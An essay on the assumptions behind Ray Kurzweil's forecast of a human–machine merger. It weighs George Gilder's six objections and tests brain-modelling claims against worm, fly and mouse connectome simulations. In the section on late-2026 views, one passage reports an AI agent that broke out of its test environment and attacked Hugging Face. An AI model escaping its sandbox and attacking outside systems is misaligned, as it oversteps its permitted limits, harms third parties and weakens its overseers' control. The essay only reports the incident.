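# The assumptions behind forecasts that humans will merge with machines, and how they have stood up to criticism

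## The forecast of a merger and the assumptions behind it

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a point around 2045 when people who have merged their minds with machine intelligence will think vastly faster and better than people do now. Their thinking would run across both the living mind and the machine. Other writers use the term for the moment when machines surpass human beings, whether or not the two merge. Whether Kurzweil's merger can happen depends on claims about brains, computers and persons that forecasters seldom set out in one place. The most compact attempt by a critic to do so is by George Gilder, an American writer on technology, who in 2020 listed six assumptions and rejected them all.

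### Kurzweil's dates and mechanism

Kurzweil became known for machines that read printed text aloud and for music synthesisers, and he later worked on AI at Google. He set out the forecast at book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its dates in a sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

By 2029, the earliest date in his forecast, Kurzweil expects computers to reach human-level intelligence and "then quickly soar past us", as he put it in a summary of a 2025 lecture in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*. He uses "human-level" somewhat loosely. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he acknowledged that for a few years AI might still fall short of the best people in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or generating deep philosophical insights.

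Kurzweil expects the merger proper to start in the 2030s. In the lecture, which MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports, he described robots the size of molecules that would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect it to the cloud. Signals would pass back and forth between remote computers and the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles language, planning and much of perception. Further layers of "virtual neurons" on those computers would extend the biological ones. In its review of the 2024 book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes his hope that this will permit more abstract thought than an organic brain can support on its own.

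Kurzweil forecasts that by 2045 people will have merged fully with AI and their intelligence will have grown a millionfold. The multiplier seems to refer to computing power. In his 2024 book he writes of people gaining millions of times the computational power that biology gave them, and he treats the growth in intelligence as a consequence. In an earlier radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he gave a billionfold increase for the same year, but for the whole civilisation of people and machines. Neither number measures how much better a person would think, because a computer that runs a million times faster does not necessarily have a million times the insight.

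Kurzweil bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. He borrows the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, but says he means it as a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite. The metaphor describes a change too large for present minds to grasp, although he expects people to improve their own thinking quickly enough to adapt as it arrives.

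Kurzweil also expects a stage before the robots. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, describes his expectation that towards the end of this decade computers will simulate particular people from the messages, photographs and videos they have left online. He calls such a copy "You 2". Creating one does not join a living mind to anything, which is one reason to separate the forecast into its parts before judging it.

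### The older idea of an intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence is older than Kurzweil's forecast and doesn't require a merger. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, popularized the idea as the Singularity in a 1993 essay, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the merger as a twist that Kurzweil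 added to Vinge's idea. This is nearly right, though Vinge did mention close links between people and computers as one possible route to superhuman intelligence. His conclusion doesn't depend on anyone taking that route.

### Four parts, and how far each can stand alone

Kurzweil's forecast has four parts:

1. Machines reach human-level intelligence.
2. Computers can simulate brains.
3. Engineers link living brains to machines.
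4. The person survives the change.

Kurzweil's 2005 book makes a similar division, with separate sections on strong AI, building models of the brain, interfaces between brains and machines, uploading, and what makes someone the same person over time.

Human-level machines could arrive without the other developments that the merger forecast assumes. Developers trained today's language models on text, without copying a human brain, and Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that are intelligent enough.

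A brain emulation is a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. A full emulation of a human brain would itself be a machine with human-level intelligence, but a machine with human-level intelligence need not be a brain emulation. An emulation also need not involve a living person, since it could be based on a scan of someone long dead.

Surgeons have linked living brains to machines in a modest way for decades. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and it neither thinks nor simulates a brain. Kurzweil's link is much more demanding, because the virtual neurons in the cloud have to behave enough like neocortex for the real neocortex to use them. His version of the third part therefore depends partly on the second, though it does not require emulating anyone's whole brain.

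The claim that a person would survive a merger is of a different sort, because it could be false even if every machine worked perfectly. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, raises a related puzzle about who a person is if part of their identity is stored in the cloud and engineers can restore it to a new body after a fatal accident. It is also possible that a person would survive such changes but that nobody will ever manage to make them.

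For a merger to happen as Kurzweil describes it, the first, third and fourth parts must all come true, together with at least some of the second. It is easy to overestimate the probability of such a combination. Someone who gave each part an 80 per cent chance, and treated the four as independent, would have to give all of them together only about 41 per cent. But the parts are connected. Kurzweil expects superintelligent AI to make the new interventions in the body possible, so in his view the success of the first part makes the third more likely. A critic of the merger therefore has to say which part the criticism applies to and how much of the rest would fail with it.

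### Where the forecasters stand in late 2026

During 2026 several people who run AI companies announced that the Singularity had begun. Kahn reports that Elon Musk said so in January. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it on a podcast in July, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk posted much the same thing that month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had started that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken more cautiously of its "foothills".

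These announcements all concern the first part of the forecast. Clark was quoting Vinge's definition, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace, and Altman had argued in 2025 for a gradual change that people would come to find routine. Nobody was reporting that humans had merged with machines. In Kurzweil's sense, then, the Singularity has not begun, and the announcements are not evidence for or against his date of 2045.

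Recent forecasts and AI's recent work in mathematics bear on Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Many critics in 2005 thought his timetable wildly optimistic. In October 2026 Hassabis put human-level AI, by which he meant AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed a demanding test for it: train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Musk expects the computing power of AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years, as Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported in July. People who sell AI have reasons to make such forecasts, which would be weak evidence on their own. But AI has also produced research. Kahn describes how OpenAI in October released 722 mathematical papers that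 an AI model had written, on more than 370 open problems.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, does not accept that the threshold has already been crossed. Fortune asked him about an incident in July in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He replied that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. In his view, a Singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. That is a demanding standard for independence, but Kurzweil's 2029 claim is about intelligence, and the merger he forecasts does not require independent machines.

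Forecasts of a merger have changed less. Musk and Altman have both said that people will eventually need to merge with computers, because they see no other hope of controlling superintelligent machines. This is a reason to want a merger, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Kurzweil, who now advises a brain-interface company called Subsense, has kept his dates, though his remarks in Fortune's November collection broaden what counts as a merger. He says that people have already put language and purpose inside machines, and that this is a way of "expanding who we are". If building or using a chatbot counts as merging, the merger has already happened and the forecast loses most of its interest. The narrower forecast, that a living brain and a machine will share the work of a single mind, is the one worth testing.

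### Gilder and the exchange of 2002

George Gilder came to AI from economics and investing. His *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) argued for supply-side economics to a very large audience, and from the 1990s he wrote about microchips, fibre optics and the internet in books and an investors' newsletter. In 1991 he co-founded the Discovery Institute, which became the leading think tank of the intelligent design movement, and he has written against the theory of evolution.

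That history is relevant because Gilder's objection to the Singularity is only partly technical. Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* reproduces a conversation with the engineer Robert J. Marks in which Gilder calls the dream of machine minds "the materialist superstition", meaning the belief that nothing exists except matter and the laws of chemistry and physics. He says human beings are creative and conscious because their Creator made them in his image. The six further arguments matter mainly to readers who do not share that view, so each has to work without it.

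Gilder and Kurzweil had already addressed some of these questions in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). The book collected attacks on Kurzweil's case for strong AI, roughly the view that a suitably built machine would really have a mind, and his replies. Jay Richards, a philosopher and senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, edited the volume and wrote its introduction with Gilder. In July 2002, Kurzweil, Richards and another contributor, William Dembski, took questions online. ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002) is the transcript.

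Richards argued that people experience their own free choices directly and should trust that experience over any theory that denies it. A computer, however, follows algorithms, perhaps with some randomness added, and he found it very hard to see how it could choose freely. Kurzweil answered that there will be machines whose anguished decisions nobody can tell from a person's, and that people will then accept these machines as conscious and responsible. He added that this was a political and psychological prediction, "not necessarily an ontological one". He conceded a fair amount with that qualification, because it leaves open whether the machines would have minds or only persuade everyone that they did.

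Kurzweil made three other claims that day that matter for Gilder's later list. He said that nonbiological systems could emulate anything found in biological ones. He also denied that a deterministic process must be predictable, since the outcome of some simple processes with fixed rules can be learned only by running a process just as long and complex. And he described the brain's growth as partly random, with genes specifying semi-random wiring that learning then organises. This account may have flaws, but it does not treat the brain as a tidy device that gives fixed answers.

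### The six assumptions

Gilder summarizes the argument of the 56-page *Gaming AI* (2020) in a list on page 50. Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute news site and therefore sympathetic to Gilder, covered the list in three articles. *The Brain Is Not a Computer* (2020) quotes the first pair, *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* (2020) the next, and *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* the last. Gilder's wording is in quotation marks here, and an explanation follows each quotation.

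1. The modelling assumption is that "A computer can deterministically model a brain." Given the state of a brain, a program could work out what that brain does next.
2. The big data assumption is "The bigger the dataset, the better. No diminishing returns to Big Data." The ten-billionth example would then help as much as the first.
3. The binary reality assumption reads "Reliable links exist between maps and territories, computational symbols, and their objects." Gilder borrows here from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a sign reaches its object only through an interpretant, an understanding that connects the two. Computers, Gilder thinks, have the signs without the understanding.
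4. The ergodicity assumption says that "In the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs." Mathematicians mean something else by "ergodic": roughly, that averages over a long enough run of a process match averages over all its possible states.
5. The locality assumption holds that "Actions of human agents reflect only immediate physical forces impinging directly on them." Gilder's complaint is that it leaves out things people remember or imagine, and influences from elsewhere.
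6. The digital time assumption is that "Time is objective and measured by discrete increments." A computer's clock ticks; time itself, Gilder suggests, may flow without steps.

Set against the four parts of the forecast, the list is uneven.

| Assumption | Part of the forecast it bears on | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Simulated brains | A brain emulation is a computer model of a brain |
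| Big data | Human-level machines | Current systems owe much of their ability to very large datasets |
| Binary reality | Human-level machines | A machine working alone has to connect its symbols to things in the world |
| Ergodicity | Human-level machines; simulated brains | A machine that learns from the past relies on the future resembling it; a simulation has to behave as the brain would from the same starting state |
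| Locality | Simulated brains; links to living brains | A simulation or an implant deals only in physical signals in and around the brain |
| Digital time | Simulated brains; links to living brains | A digital computer moves in steps, and a link to one has to translate continuous nerve signals into steps and back |

Nothing on the list concerns the survival of the person, and the third part of the forecast is barely addressed. This is a gap in a case against merging, because in a merger the living brain remains part of the system. If machines need an interpretant to connect symbols with things, the human partner already has one and could perhaps supply it for both. Other critics have filled the gap with assumptions about brain interfaces and personal identity, and have added one about whether human thought is computable, that is, whether a step-by-step procedure could carry it out.

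Readers of the book disagree about what the six assumptions are premises of. Mind Matters presents them as beliefs common to people who think we will merge with our machines. A review in the *Independent Review*, the journal of the Independent Institute, treats them as premises of human-level AI, which it says Gilder considers impossible. Gilder's own summary on page 51 fits neither description exactly, because it lists what "AI assumes" and refers to the closed world of a program that plays the board game Go. The *Independent Review*'s description is more accurate, judging by the table and by what Gilder says elsewhere. The Independent Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Cannot Think but It Can Transform the Economy* (2021), which introduces an interview with him, defines the singularity as the point when AI prevails and human history ends. In the conversation with Marks, too, he objects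 to the idea that machines will usurp human minds, but he is happy for AI to "amplify and extend" them.

Gilder tells Marks that Kurzweil's statements are growing more modest, because Kurzweil now says that the Singularity will improve people rather than displace them. But Kurzweil was already forecasting a merger in his 2005 book, which divides history into six epochs and calls the fifth "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence". He also stated some of his assumptions more openly than Gilder's account suggests. In the same book, he replies to critics who appealed to analog processing, quantum computing, the limits of computation and theism.

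### Three questions for each assumption

According to the *Independent Review*, Gilder regards all six assumptions as necessary for a silicon mind. If he is right, a single false assumption is enough to refute the forecast. That reasoning is valid, but he still has to show that the forecast depends on a given assumption and that the assumption is false. The reviewer, who is broadly on Gilder's side, complains that in these arguments "the nail is rarely driven home." Readers have to supply much of the reasoning themselves to judge whether the arguments succeed. Gilder brings up cellular automata, the quantum Zeno effect and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but drops each one a sentence later. He also cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's mathematics of creativity, in which creativity consists of unexpected bits of information, and concludes that computers cannot be creative as people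 are without explaining why.

For each assumption, we can ask whether forecasters hold it, whether the forecast needs it, and whether it is true. The argument depends only on the last two answers, since a forecast can come true even if the people who made it held some false beliefs. But if forecasters don't hold an assumption, Gilder may be refuting a position that nobody holds.

The main difficulty is judging whether the forecast needs the assumption or only something weaker. For example, Kurzweil credits large datasets, along with better algorithms, for much of the recent progress in AI. That can be true even if each new batch of data helps less than the one before. The forecast requires the gains, from data or anything else, to be large enough, but they can still diminish. So Gilder could be right that the assumption is false as he words it, and that would not weaken the forecast.

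The strength of the modelling assumption depends heavily on the word "deterministically". Kurzweil's 2002 remarks about semi-random wiring suggest that he would be content to drop the word. The assumption would then be that a computer can model a brain closely enough to reproduce what it does, including any element of chance. This is weaker than the claim Gilder attacks, but it is still a very large claim about brains.

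## Simulated worm, fly and mouse brains: can a computer model a brain?

The assumption that a computer can model any brain is easiest to test on animals whose nervous systems biologists have already mapped. Such a map, called a connectome, records the neurons and the connections between them. If the assumption is correct, a computer should be able to model a brain with a few hundred neurons and a published connectome.

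### The roundworm's missing signals

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons through printed microscope images with coloured pens. Gilder draws a discouraging lesson from this. In a passage of *Gaming AI* that Mind Matters quotes, he recalls Antony Stretton, who had studied nematodes for four decades, telling him that the connectome does not explain how the worm's brain works. Stretton added, "I 'knew' more about the nematode brain when I started than I do now."

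Stretton was being sardonic, but a wiring diagram does leave a lot out. It shows where neurons meet at synapses, the junctions that carry signals from one neuron to the next. It often doesn't show whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, how strong the effect is, or how long it lasts.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, then used a laser to activate one neuron every 30 seconds while a microscope recorded activity across the whole head. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating one neuron changed the activity of the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

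The team then built a computer simulation from the connectome and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have, scoring below zero on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The match was still poor when the researchers kept the wiring but tuned the strength and sign of every connection to fit their own measurements.

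One reason is that neurons also signal without wires. Some release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it set off many other neurons, including three types that the simulation had predicted would stay quiet. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second.

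The worms' nervous systems may not have behaved normally in the experiment, because the engineered worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less and the researchers held them still during recording. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But part of the mismatch doesn't depend on any simulation, because many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response.

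Stretton was therefore right that the wiring alone does not explain the worm, but that doesn't mean a computer cannot model it. Randi and colleagues built a second simulation from the responses they had measured, and it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than any simulation based on anatomy. The connectome lacked ordinary physical information, which a computer could use once somebody had collected it.

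*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to simulate a whole worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls, but signals run only from its neurons to its body. In BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, signals also run from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and drives a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. It does little else, and no worm simulation in the review includes neuropeptides. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

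*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeats Randi's experiment in a simulation of the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Left alone, the simulated network settled into a state that favours forward movement. But nobody has emulated the whole worm, forty years after its connectome was published.

### Two models of the fruit fly

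The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons, and models based on its wiring have done better. The FlyWire consortium published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). Researchers cut a female fly's brain into extremely thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent the equivalent of 33 working years correcting its mistakes. The map contains about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, along with predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, a clue to whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

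Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working simulation with very few additions. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron downstream in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The effect fades within milliseconds and the voltage drifts back towards rest. If enough inputs arrive close together to raise the voltage to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

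The researchers took almost all the numbers in the model from earlier studies or from the connectome. They adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain. They chose that value so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce a realistic firing rate in a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

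The result depended on the wiring. With the real connectome, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron fire in every run. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions on living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them caused it. Overall, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check, including many from outside this test, were correct.

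The headline figure makes the model look a little better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Shiu and colleagues also report accuracy without this test, and it falls to 84 per cent. The 10 successes out of 11 are better evidence, and so are two predictions that were hard to guess. The model predicted that a class of taste neurons previously linked with attraction to salt would discourage feeding, and it did. It also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would fail to excite a grooming neuron despite 78 direct synapses onto it, because in the model other neurons cancel the signal on the way. Recordings confirmed that the grooming neuron was not excited.

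Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so the model can't represent a neuron that quietens a normally active one. This is probably why it got two inhibitory neuron types wrong. It also misjudged a neuron called Usnea. Blocking the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea affected flies' behaviour much as switching off the whole neuron did, which suggests that Usnea relies on the kind of chemical signal that the worm experiment revealed. The model also omits direct electrical connections between neurons, differences in neurons' shape, and internal states such as hunger. The researchers did not expect its firing rates to be accurate, and in most of their tests they checked only whether something would happen.

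Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, made up for missing information in a different way. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixed which neurons were linked and the relative strength of many links, but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts. To find them, the team trained the network to judge the direction and speed of movement in film clips, without using any recordings from real neurons.

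The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The typical answer among the ten versions was right for all 32, and the best single version was right for 30. The models also identified the two families of neurons that detect the direction of movement. They needed training on the task as well as the connectome. With the wiring alone, they could still separate light from dark but were poor at detecting direction.

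Even together they did not fully determine how the model worked, because the 50 versions fell into groups that worked differently inside. In one group a certain neuron responded to upward movement, as it does in the fly; in another it responded to downward movement, and in a third to neither. The correct group's average error on the training task was only slightly lower, at 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the second group and 5.357 for the third. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to apply the method to people. Biologists know that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, and they could check the answer against decades of recordings, but for most small circuits in the human cortex nobody could say what task to train the model on.

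The fly's results look much better than the worm's, but the tests were different. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, while the fly models mostly had to answer yes-or-no questions correctly about circuits with a known purpose. Worms may also depend more on drifting chemical signals, which can cross a tiny body quickly. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm experiment as a warning that their own model will do badly wherever such signals matter.

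### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had put a fly's brain into a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the insect walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. The brain was essentially the model that Shiu, now a scientist at Eon, had published in 2024. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the new part was the connection between brain and body, which Eon had not released. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the software that turned neural signals into steps.

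Researchers published a larger map in September, after ten years of work. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this first complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the nerves that control the body. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a simulated fly moving around in the video game Minecraft. Other people soon had virtual flies playing games and controlling a robot.

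The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the projects whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly appears to play a rhythm game, but its creator acknowledged that the system had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

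Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. The copies of people that Kurzweil calls "You 2", based on messages and videos, would also be simulations, as would a fly that walks convincingly because a programmer has supplied the walking. Shiu's model is closer to an emulation, because its successes depend on the real connections, but it omits much of what makes a fly's neurons act as they do.

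### From a cubic millimetre of mouse to a human brain

Nobody has mapped a whole mammal's brain. The largest detailed reconstruction, published in 2025 by the American research consortium MICrONS, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Software identified some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it, and people have so far corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare the neurons' wiring with their activity in one animal, which they can rarely do.

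Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. According to The Decoder, Eon planned in March to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. That plan is hard to reconcile with how little of the brain has been mapped, though AI is making mapping much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

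Recording living neurons is harder to scale up than mapping dead ones. Researchers can slice and photograph a preserved brain for as long as they like. To record from a living brain, they have to keep the animal alive while light or electrodes reach every cell, and physics limits both methods. The best recordings in mice reach about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to stay ahead of recording for the foreseeable future. If they are right, anyone who wants to emulate a large brain will have to work out how a neuron behaves from its structure, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

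In his conversation with Marks, which Mind Matters reproduces, Gilder says that a map of all the connections in the internet takes about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), and that a map of the connections in one human brain, its connectome, takes about the same. He concludes that one brain is as densely connected as the whole internet.

The figure for the brain is about right if it refers to the raw photographs. A team from Harvard and Google imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in work published in 2024, and the images filled about 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes). A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.3 million cubic millimetres:

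1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 1.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ bytes

That is nearly two zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. They add that AI-based compression has shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes (0.02 zettabytes).

A connectome, however, is what researchers extract from the photographs. The human brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so two of them, the sender and the receiver, fit into about 10 bytes:

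10¹⁴ synapses × 10 bytes = 10¹⁵ bytes

This is one petabyte, a millionth of Gilder's figure. There is a similar gap for the fly. Photographs of its brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about 80 terabytes, while a list of its 50 million synapses, at 10 bytes each, would take up 500 megabytes.

A bare list would not be enough for an emulation, as the worm experiment shows. But even if every synapse needed a thousand bytes to describe its strength, chemistry and recent history, the total would be 100 petabytes, or a ten-thousandth of a zettabyte. Gilder's figure for the internet is also doubtful. A zettabyte is roughly the traffic the internet carried in a year around 2016, and a map of the internet's connections would be far smaller. He compares photographs of a brain's network with what seems to be the internet's traffic, which tells us little about how complex either network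 is.

### Twelve watts and ten megawatts

Gilder adds that a human brain runs on 12 to 14 watts while the internet uses gigawatts. The brain is remarkably efficient, but the internet serves billions of people and doesn't simulate a brain for any of them. If it used 100 gigawatts and had five billion users, each user's share would be 20 watts, not far from what a brain uses.

A better question is how much power a simulated brain would use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip can do the arithmetic fast enough but holds less than a third of a terabyte. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so by simple scaling, simulating one would take several thousand of these chips. At more than a kilowatt each, they would draw about ten megawatts. This rough estimate,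 which more realistic neurons would increase, suggests that current hardware needs nearly a million times the power of a human brain.

A large laboratory could supply ten megawatts, so energy does not make brain emulation impossible. It is a bigger obstacle to a merger that ordinary people could join. If a billion people each had an extension the size of a whole brain running on today's chips, they would use hundreds of times as much power as humanity does now. Kurzweil's timetable therefore depends on computers becoming vastly more efficient, as he expects, or on the extra neurons being fewer or simpler than real ones. Gilder has identified a real constraint, although his comparison with the internet doesn't make it clear.

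### Hormones, gases and levels

Long before Gilder, other critics had asked whether neurons and their connections are the right things to simulate. Thomas Ray, a biologist known for evolving self-copying computer programs, described the brain as a chemical organ in a chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*. Neurons send some chemicals precisely across a single synapse. Others are gases that spread through the tissue, or hormones that arrive in the blood. Ray thought a metal computer works on principles too different for it ever to copy all this exactly.

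Kurzweil replied that a program can represent chemical signals as well as electrical ones, and that a useful model need not be exact. He is surely right about the first point, because chemists routinely simulate diffusing molecules. But the worm and fly experiments support Ray's view that the chemical signals matter. The signals he described turned out to be fast and specific enough that a model based on the wiring alone will sometimes be wrong about what a neuron does next.

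Anthony Bell, a computational neuroscientist whom Kurzweil answers in his 2005 book, argued that brains lack the separation between physical workings and program that engineers build into computers. A programmer can ignore the electrons because a computer's physical workings do not interfere with its program. In a brain, molecules alter synapses, synapses alter the firing of neurons, and the firing changes which molecules the cells produce. If influences run in both directions like this, it may not be possible to model the brain at the level of neurons and ignore everything below.

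Mind Matters also challenges the modelling assumption, quoting the neuroscientist Yuri Danilov, who says that the brain contains no programmer and no algorithms. He may be right, but a computer can model things that do not run programs. Weather forecasters simulate thunderstorms every day, for example, and thunderstorms contain no algorithms. Kurzweil similarly replies to Bell that engineers separate program from machine for convenience, and that a program can represent several levels and the interactions between them.

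Kurzweil also argued that a system is often simpler at a higher level. A single cell in the pancreas is very complicated, yet a model of how the whole organ regulates insulin can leave out most of what happens inside each cell. This is a good argument for organs like the pancreas, whose function we understand well enough to know which details to discard. For the brain, Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details an emulation needs is a central and unresolved question. They list supporting cells, electrical junctions and drifting chemicals among the candidates. Bell has given a reason to expect that a model of the brain will need more detail, and therefore more computing power, than a network of simple neurons, but he hasn't shown that a computer can't model a brain.

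### Exact prediction and good enough imitation

Taken strictly, the word "deterministically" in Gilder's modelling assumption requires exact prediction, and research on the worm gives reason to doubt that anyone will achieve it. Randi and colleagues found that the same stimulus to the same neuron often produced a response one time and none the next, and that the direction of the effect sometimes changed. They suspect that the causes were the worm's recent history, its internal state and differences between animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

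The forecast needs only the weaker version, which allows for chance. If a real worm responds differently from one trial to the next, it would be odd to demand that a simulated worm match one particular trial. A reasonable test is whether the simulation varies in the same way and over the same range as the animal. (Whether a machine that moves in time steps can represent continuous signals closely enough is a separate problem.)

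How accurate a brain model must be depends on its purpose. Kurzweil's virtual neurons would have to work with a living neocortex, but they would not have to reproduce anyone's memories, which would stay in the person's own brain. Copying a whole person into a computer is much more demanding, because the emulation would have to remember what that person remembers and decide as that person would. Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show whether the copy was conscious.

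No existing model meets either standard. The fly models come closest to the lower one, since their simulated circuits give many of the right responses despite crude neurons and incomplete data, but neither model has learned from experience as a fly can. On present evidence, the strict modelling assumption is probably false. The weaker one is partly confirmed for small circuits but untested for a human brain.

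### What neuroscientists expect

Whether anyone could copy a particular person depends on where the brain keeps its memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about this in autumn 2024. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. The respondents disagreed about what level of detail someone would have to read to recover a memory.

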